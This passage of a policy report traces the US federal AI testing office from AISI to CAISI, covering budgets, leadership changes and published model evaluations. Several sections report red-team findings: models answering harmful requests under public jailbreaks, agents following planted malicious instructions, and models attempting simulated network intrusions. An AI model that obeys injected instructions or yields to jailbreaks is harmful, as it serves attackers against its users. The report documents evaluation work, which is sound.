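The best defense of the computing-power threshold is that computing power is one of the few things a developer can know before training begins. A company ordering chips and data can calculate the size of the run before there is a model to test. The threshold was also used only to determine which developers the bureau would question about test results and safeguards. The bureau said it would update the thresholds as technology advanced and asked for comments on them.

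This is a good defence of using computing power as an early warning, but it does not cover small, dangerous models. Executive Order 14409 later selected models by their tested cyber capabilities instead. That avoids relying on a poor proxy, but someone has to test the model first.

Others thought the proposal relied too much on the companies. Under the draft, the government would have learned about a model's dangers mainly from the company that built it. In *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked for a voluntary channel for reports from individual employees and third parties as well.

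### The unfinished rule

In December 2024, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security's agenda of planned rules listed the reporting requirement at the "Final Rule Stage", the last step before a rule takes effect. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 three weeks later.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), published that September, still showed the rule at the same stage on the bureau's agenda. The department had neither finished nor withdrawn the rule by then, and its formal status since is unclear.

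The listing is poor evidence that the administration meant to finish the rule. More than a dozen other final-stage entries appear in both agendas, so the bureau may have carried old items forward. A proposed rule is also not binding, and this one cited Biden's now-revoked order as part of its legal authority.

The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act. The bureau's proposal relied on the Act and on Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order that delegates the president's powers under the Act to departments. A later administration could try to use them for a new survey. Most of the Act expires unless renewed, so that administration would have to check that Congress had kept the relevant powers in force. It would also have to follow the delegation as Trump amended it in March 2026 through *Executive Order No. 14391. Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026).

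### What the government had to ask for

The Action Plan makes recommendations on some of the same subjects, but none requires developers to report. The table compares the Biden-era reporting requirement with the closest recommendations in AGORA's copy of the plan.

| Subject | Duty under Executive Order 14110 | Closest recommendation in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Report current and planned training | Collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects |
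| Model weights | Report who holds them and how they are protected | Work with American developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders |
| Red-team results | Give them to the government | Evaluate models "in partnership with frontier AI developers" |
| Computing clusters | Report their location and total power | Explore ways to verify that advanced chips are not in countries of concern; seek agreements giving the military priority access to computing in an emergency |

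On training runs, the plan recommends gathering information only about foreign projects, while Biden had also wanted to know what American companies were about to build. The plan cites the Defense Production Act for its investment powers, which are in Title III and separate from the power to demand information.

After January 2025, the government had to ask for several things that section 4.2 had entitled it to demand. The most important was advance notice of training, because a test arranged shortly before release comes months after a company has decided to train a model. The government could also no longer demand a full list of large models and clusters, details of how companies protected their weights, or test results that a developer might prefer to keep private.

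Voluntary testing agreements can supply some of this information, and may reveal more about a particular model than a company's written answers would. Executive Order 14409 later added a voluntary route for early access, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes as stopping short of licensing or compulsory clearance. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act took up the idea of statutory reporting duties. Voluntary arrangements, however, cover only what a company agrees to show. Section 4.2 would have required a developer to report a powerful model that it trained for internal use and never offered for testing, but the Action Plan does not require this.

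## The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Without compulsory reporting, the government relied mainly on one small office at NIST to find out for itself what frontier models could do. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It kept most of its tasks through both changes, but it never had a secure budget, and in 2026 it went through two directors in about three months.

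### Founding and legal footing

The Biden administration announced AISI in early November 2023, two days after Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department created the institute under its existing powers, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, from May 2026, credits the order with establishing it. Congress had not defined the institute's tasks, given its director a fixed term or required the department to keep it open, so a later Commerce Secretary could change or close it without a vote in Congress.

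In February 2024 the department chose Elizabeth Kelly to direct AISI and Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist, as its chief technology officer. According to ANSI (2024), the private organisation that coordinates American technical standards, Tabassi's job was to shape research, guidance and model evaluations that would "identify and mitigate AI safety risks". For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute.

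### Departures and job cuts in early 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. That month, press reports said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, many of them recent hires still on probation. AISI was particularly vulnerable to the cuts because it was so new. The administration also left the institute out of its delegation to an AI summit in Paris, as Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) noted.

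NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 2,675 positions in its main research account in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a fall of about 8%. Positions in AI rose from 81 to 93 over the same period, so NIST spared AI from the general reduction, at least on paper. But these figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and some of the positions were vacant. In 2025 NIST had the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff working on AI. The totals also don't show how many experienced testers left AISI or who replaced them.

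### The June 2025 renaming

At the end of May 2025, Axios reported that officials planned to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was still talking about safety that week. In remarks quoted by ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he described a place where people could ask "Is this a safe model?" and promised that the government would not regulate the answer.

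The final name, which Lutnick announced on 3 June, left out "safety". In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement also set out CAISI's tasks.

| Subject | AISI under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements |
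| Risks to evaluate | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Guidance | Safe and trustworthy AI | Security of AI systems; help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Foreign models | No comparable task | Assess adversaries' models for capabilities, backdoors and foreign influence; track their adoption |
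| Other governments | Cooperation with foreign safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; secure US dominance of AI standards |

CAISI kept the core of the institute's testing work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and look for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. It would also coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

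The description no longer mentioned wider social harms, but Biden had left most of that work to other agencies. The word "demonstrable" could matter more, since it gives officials a reason to set aside dangers that no test has yet revealed. But the phrase "such as" leaves CAISI free to study risks that Lutnick did not name.

The new tasks are mostly about competition with other countries, especially China. In March 2026, CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five focus areas to NIST's outside advisers: AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). None was explicitly about finding dangerous abilities in American models. But lists of priorities have been an unreliable guide to what the office does, since in May the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test such models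 before release.

Lutnick described CAISI's foreign role as defending American companies against foreign regulators, but NIST's news list includes a joint exercise between CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The list also includes guidance, issued under the third name, on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating advanced AI. AISI could have published similar guidance under Biden.

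### Two more name changes

In 2026 NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that had advised on AI guidelines since the Biden years. The National (2026) reported that the group became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with "newly expanded goals" that include innovation and adoption. NIST said the change would help it carry out the Action Plan.

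CAISI was renamed a second time for reasons unrelated to its work. At the end of September, Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had adopted the term by mid-November. NIST changed the office's name to match. The office's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other noticeable edit replaces references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff". Some of the work on the page still carries the name CAISI.

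### Work without a budget

Seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the Action Plan gave CAISI a much longer list of tasks, but no money or staff for any of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has produced the closest thing to a cost estimate. IFP grouped the plan's tasks with those in Lutnick's statement and estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year in a "limited" scenario and $84 million a year in an "equipped" one.

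| CAISI's task in the Action Plan | Money or staff |
|---|---|
| Evaluate American frontier models for national-security risks | None with the plan; NIST later requested $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign models in fiscal 2027 |
| Examine foreign models for backdoors, and Chinese models for state propaganda | None with the plan; the same $11 million request would cover testing, and a further $5 million would cover research and published evaluations |
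| Recruit leading AI researchers | None with the plan; NIST later requested 34 positions |
| Help write guidelines so agencies can run their own evaluations | None with the plan; no separate amount in the 2027 request |
| Bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year | None with the plan; within reach of IFP's limited version |
| Join a military research programme on interpreting and controlling AI, and help run hackathons to find flaws | None with the plan; beyond IFP's limited version |
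| Help set up a centre for sharing information on AI-related security threats | None with the plan; only minimal involvement in IFP's limited version |
| Add AI to industry's incident-response standards, and help developers protect their models from theft | None with the plan; possible only in IFP's equipped version |
| Help write security standards for AI data centres | None with the plan; no separate amount in the 2027 request |

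IFP put the direct cost of this work at $52 million a year, nearly half of it for developing evaluations and standards. Computing power, contracts, managers and support staff made up the rest of the $84 million total. IFP was arguing for a bigger budget, and its model overstates the cost of administrative staff by applying one senior salary to every employee. Its lower estimate still looks reasonable because NIST independently requested almost the same amount.

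### The money CAISI had

In January 2026 Congress agreed on NIST's funding for that fiscal year. The explanatory statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was to expand that work through CAISI. Congress therefore protected NIST's AI work as a whole better than CAISI, which had a maximum but no minimum. That maximum was the same as AISI's two years earlier, although CAISI had a longer list of tasks.

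CAISI could also draw on a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances agencies' technology projects. By IFP's count, the loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, brought CAISI's annual funding to about $15 million. But the loan predated both the Action Plan and the name CAISI, so it was not new money for the plan's tasks.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged the shortage at a House hearing on the plan in January, saying that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration then asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million in fiscal 2027. (*NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives $28 million, apparently because it includes an adjustment for inflation.) CAISI's was the only programme increase in NIST's request. The administration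 proposed cutting quantum research by $29.5 million and biotechnology by $20.4 million, and ending federal support for a network of advisers to small manufacturers.

The request would have paid for 34 positions, including five scientists to evaluate models and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST expected to fill them gradually, so they would amount to 25 full-time staff in the first year. The highest-paid position had a salary of $169,279. IFP assumed $195,200 for a typical technical employee and argued that team leaders would need more, since CAISI competes with AI companies for the same people. Even with the requested funding, NIST might have struggled to fill the senior posts.

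NIST also told Congress to expect eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase, or four without it. The $5 million for research and publication was meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values", which is a different purpose from measuring weapons risks.

The increase had not arrived by late 2026. A headline in the American Institute of Physics (AIP) science-policy bulletin *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) refers to a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds agencies near the previous year's spending. Earlier that month, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year. That was about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

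NIST does not separate CAISI's staff from the rest of its AI workforce, but the budget roughly limits how many people CAISI can employ. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contracts.

CAISI's small budget was partly the administration's own choice. IFP estimated that NIST's leaders could choose how to spend roughly 70% of its main research account, so they could have moved funds to CAISI without a new appropriation from Congress. The Commerce Department's fund for one-off investments was another possible source.

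### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department brought in Collin Burns, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, to run CAISI. Axios reported that he was pushed out after four days, and the Associated Press later described his departure as a firing.

Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. A Commerce spokesperson told MeriTalk that Fall would bring "the scientific leadership needed" for the United States to lead in evaluating frontier models.

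Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months. An official then said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The statement MeriTalk quoted in April had not mentioned this. If the official was right, the department had left CAISI without a permanent head while it was negotiating new testing agreements with companies.

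The job then passed to Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had been sworn in as NIST's director three weeks earlier. ANSI (2026) reported in September that Raman was still running both organisations. NIST has more than 2,500 staff and works on subjects as varied as quantum physics and fire safety, so Raman could give only part of his time to his role as CAISI's acting director.

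In July, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In the latest clear report of who was in charge, the Associated Press wrote on 8 November that CAISI still had no permanent director and that the head of NIST was also serving as its acting director.

According to the same article, two former officials said anonymously that the administration had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might soften or suppress inconvenient findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

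CAISI was also competing for the president's attention. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI at the White House. Clayton would lead a new task force that had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Whether the new name protected the office

Some observers thought the 2025 renaming saved the institute. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed it in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of AISI's "core mission under a new name". MacKenzie credited support from both parties, industry and the public. On this view, removing the word "safety", which Trump's allies associated with Biden, allowed the administration to keep the testers and give them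 more to do.

Later events give this view some support. The administration gave CAISI a central role in the Action Plan and proposed more than doubling its budget while cutting much of the rest of NIST. The new tasks also won it allies. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials to defend CAISI after reports that they had restricted its work. He praised it for helping American AI companies and for exposing security flaws in Chinese models, a task that came from Lutnick's mandate, not AISI's (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

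The name may have mattered less than its defenders suppose. The draft that Axios described in May 2025 still had "Safety" in the title and largely the same duties. Officials had apparently decided to keep the body before they settled on its name. They may have found it useful to have people in government who could test models.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, took the opposite view from MacKenzie, describing the renaming as a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The office's tasks on foreign regulation and competition with China fit that description, but its continued testing for biological, chemical and cyber dangers does not. "Above all" is too strong for an office that kept examining American companies' unreleased models.

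Carvao's worry has held up best on accountability. During 2026 the administration removed one director within days, left the post without a permanent holder for months and loosened CAISI's separation from the White House. By the time of the Associated Press article, the office had also stopped publishing its research on models, although it still issued guidance and was inviting comments on a new draft until February 2027. None of these changes required Congress to act. Trump's first renaming may have helped the office survive, but it did not stop officials from interfering with its work. Budd could only ask the White House to "continue to allow CAISI to perform its important mission", because no law required it to do so.

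## Model evaluations by the federal testers, 2024 to 2026

The federal testers kept examining unreleased American models after the change of president, under much the same voluntary arrangements. Their public reporting changed far more. In late 2024, AISI and its British counterpart published joint reports on two American models. The evaluations CAISI published under Trump were of Chinese models, and in June 2026 administration officials told it to pause even those.

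### Testing agreements with developers

On 29 August 2024, AISI announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The memoranda also provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and AISI planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda gave the government no power to delay a release.

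These agreements did not rest on Executive Order 14110, so its revocation did not end them. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that both were "ongoing" and had updated terms. In February 2025, within weeks of the revocation, the office announced a joint research agreement with a new partner, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

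CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before and after release and joint research, terms close to those Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in 2024. The new agreements also support testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that the Commerce Department set up under Biden in November 2024.

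NIST said the testing deals announced in May built on its earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to similar terms in 2024. It also calls the May announcement "a sharp reversal" of the White House's hands-off policy, a description that may be fair to the politics but is misleading about the testing.

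NIST also disclosed that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want these versions because when a model refuses a request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. Developers build safeguards in two layers, training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding separate filters that block suspicious questions and answers.

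CAISI used this access for a later report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in which it measured the abilities of three American models with the filters switched off but their trained refusals still in place. The scores may therefore understate what an attacker could get from a stolen copy whose refusals had been removed. One of the three was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had at first given only to a limited group of organisations because of its hacking ability.

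NIST announced in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but only a handful of the results are public. The total includes evaluations done after a model's release as well as before, so CAISI did not necessarily examine 40 models in advance.

Little more is public about the agreements than about the results. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the administration did not disclose the agreements' details. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had, according to press reports, removed documentation about the agreements, and requested an answer by 1 September (Khanna, 2026).

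### The joint tests with Britain in 2024

AISI and the British institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their results that November. In December they reported on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the reports are still the clearest public record of how the American testers examined domestic models before release.

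The institutes tested each model's biological knowledge, hacking ability, and skill at software and AI development, and compared the results with those of earlier models from both companies. They also tested Claude's safeguards.

AISI's main hacking test was Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges taken from security competitions. In each one, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system or decode protected data to find a hidden piece of text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges, and o1-preview, an early version of o1, solved 35%. The full o1 solved 45%, including three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had solved.

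In the test of AI development, a model had to make another machine-learning system faster or more accurate. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant the best improvement humans had achieved. Claude averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best comparison model.

AISI tested Claude's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In most cases, Claude gave answers it should have withheld.

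The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a verdict on whether either model was safe to release. Both reports appeared a few weeks after the models' public release, so even under Biden, the developer and the government learned the results of pre-release testing before the public did.

### From American models to Chinese ones

CAISI published its first large evaluation under the new name on 30 September 2025, two months after the Action Plan recommended studying Chinese models. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

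DeepSeek's models were close to the American ones on knowledge and further behind on tasks that take many steps. CAISI repeated the main scores in a later evaluation. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and Opus 4 scored 90.2%. On Cybench, V3.1 solved 40.0% of the challenges and GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in published software, V3.1 scored 54.8% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

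The differences in security were larger. CAISI ran the models as agents that could use tools such as email on a user's behalf, and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

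CAISI also measured things AISI's 2024 reports had not covered, including how often a model repeated the Chinese government's positions, how much it cost to run and how widely people had downloaded it. CAISI added these measures because of its new mandate to track foreign models and their adoption.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, against the same American models except GPT-5-mini. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models. Kimi scored 40.0% on Cybench, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, but its 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics competition was the highest score in the comparison.

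To measure censorship, CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in four languages and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points each answer agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company testing the model only in English would have missed most of this agreement. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since September, so these percentages cannot be compared with those in the DeepSeek report.

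### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

The most detailed comparison of overall ability came on 1 May 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American models about two months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects. Seven were public. The other two, a semi-private set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own PortBench, were held back so that developers could not train on them. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language.

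| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Expert science | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
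| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

Averaging these percentages would be a poor way to rank the models, because some tests are much harder than others. CAISI instead borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves it is

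p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability (θ) equals the task's difficulty (δ). CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fitted all the results, then converted ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better, since 10^(460/400) ≈ 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

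CAISI converted the score into months by comparing it with a trend line for the best American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The table shows that DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests. The gap came from hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where it fell well behind. One likely reason is that developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, which raises a model's scores on them without making it generally better. That would explain the weak results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which were held back, but not the hacking result, because CAISI drew those challenges from a public platform.

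The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's choices. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, and for this model it measured hacking and abstract reasoning with only one benchmark each. Different weights or benchmarks could have produced a shorter gap. CAISI did fix its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which guarded against the most obvious abuse, picking benchmarks to suit a preferred result.

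CAISI found DeepSeek's model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare costs. DeepSeek's model cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models during the implementation of Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed the order a week earlier, assigning other agencies to build classified cyber benchmarks. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the Journal's account and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

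CAISI could apparently continue to test models and share its findings within the government. The Journal linked the decision to growing worry that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. It also described a disagreement within the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal presented the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

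Security is a good reason to keep some test results secret, because a description of how a model broke into a particular program could help an attacker do the same. It is a weaker reason for withholding the kind of report CAISI had been publishing, which was mostly scores, comparisons and descriptions of method. The rivalry between agencies may better explain why the instruction was so broad, but the evidence for that comes from anonymous officials with a stake in the outcome.

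Senator Budd responded to this instruction in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, dated 26 June, defending CAISI. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies that build models and tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Budd noted that Executive Order 14409 let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share its assessments with developers and researchers, and proposed that the agency and CAISI work together.

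In a letter that did not bind the White House, Senator Ted Budd supported the administration's aim of protecting critical infrastructure and asked only that it let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The headline of his press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), was firmer because it left out that qualification.

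### What CAISI published afterwards

CAISI resumed publishing within six weeks. On 17 July, it released its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (NIST, 2026). It rated the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

To test hacking ability, CAISI used ExploitBench, a public test built around 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its own choosing. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

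GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how the request looked. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI had it build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. However, none of 31 public attacks hijacked it when it was working as an agent, a clear improvement on DeepSeek's models of the year before.

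On 23 July the British and American testers reported jointly on another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, a few days before the company was due to release the model's weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers ExploitBench and a simulated attack on a company's network. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

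Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to. They added that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

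Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the testers did not name. The American models were probably newer than Mythos Preview, because their average was far higher than the score CAISI had published for it six days earlier. CAISI had named every American model it used in the GLM-5.2 report. Without the names, readers could still compare Chinese and American models but could not see the results of individual American companies.

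The July reports also had no results on censorship. Khanna complained about this in August, pointing out that the Action Plan had recommended that CAISI publish evaluations of Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. The plan's wording, "as appropriate", leaves officials room to decide. The June instruction probably doesn't fully explain the omission, because CAISI had already left censorship out of its account of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published five weeks before the instruction.

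The center resumed publishing evaluations in July, but only of Chinese models and on fewer subjects, and it seems to have stopped again. The Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News on 8 November, that the center had stopped publishing its research. It appears to have published no evaluation of a named model since the one of Kimi K3.

Some related work still reached the public. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale had developed the questions with the center under the 2025 agreement. It tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best at about 67%. The models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale announced the results, although its head of policy told FedScoop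 that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject.

The center also continued to publish advice on method, and on 24 November it invited comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. In July, NIST had opened a separate public platform for grading models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Neither the guide nor the platform replaces a government report on what a particular frontier model can do.

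### Whether the reports on China served trade policy

The change of subject invites the criticism that CAISI had become a marketing arm for American AI. Lutnick presented the first DeepSeek report as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign models. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment included Z.ai's revenue and stock-market value, which have no bearing on whether its model is dangerous. Budd valued the reports partly because they steered businesses away from Chinese products.

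CAISI's wording occasionally leaned the same way. It described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. Yet CAISI itself measured a rise from 36.7% to 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real software.

The testers appear to have used sound methods and applied them to both countries' models. AISI used Cybench on Claude and o1 in 2024, and CAISI later included it in its tests of DeepSeek and Kimi. CAISI ran the Chinese models on the settings their developers recommended, and reproduced some of the developers' scores to check that it had set the models up properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a special prompt from Z.ai that raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. It also published findings that were awkward for American companies, such as DeepSeek's lower prices.

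UK AISI's work gives the results on hacking some outside support. The institute has no obvious interest in promoting American companies, and it endorsed the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. It also chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its own tests because they were candidates to lead open-weight models in hacking ability, which fits CAISI's judgement that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when Z.ai released it.

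The comparison of safeguards is less even. CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters on, as the public would use them. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek add to their online services. CAISI acknowledged that tests through those services might give different results. Its approach makes sense for open-weight models, since a criminal can download one and avoid the filters, but a business can learn little from it about the safety of the online versions.

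CAISI's good methods are a defense against the charge that its numbers were wrong, but not against the objection to what it chose to publish. Throughout this period it tested American models, including some that only a small group could use, but it published their scores only for comparison with Chinese models. It reported in detail how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, and published no comparable report on any new American model. Part of the reason may be practical and separate from trade policy, since American developers shared unreleased models voluntarily and could stop doing so, whereas CAISI could download a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone.

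## National-security testing, from the October 2024 memorandum to Executive Order 14409

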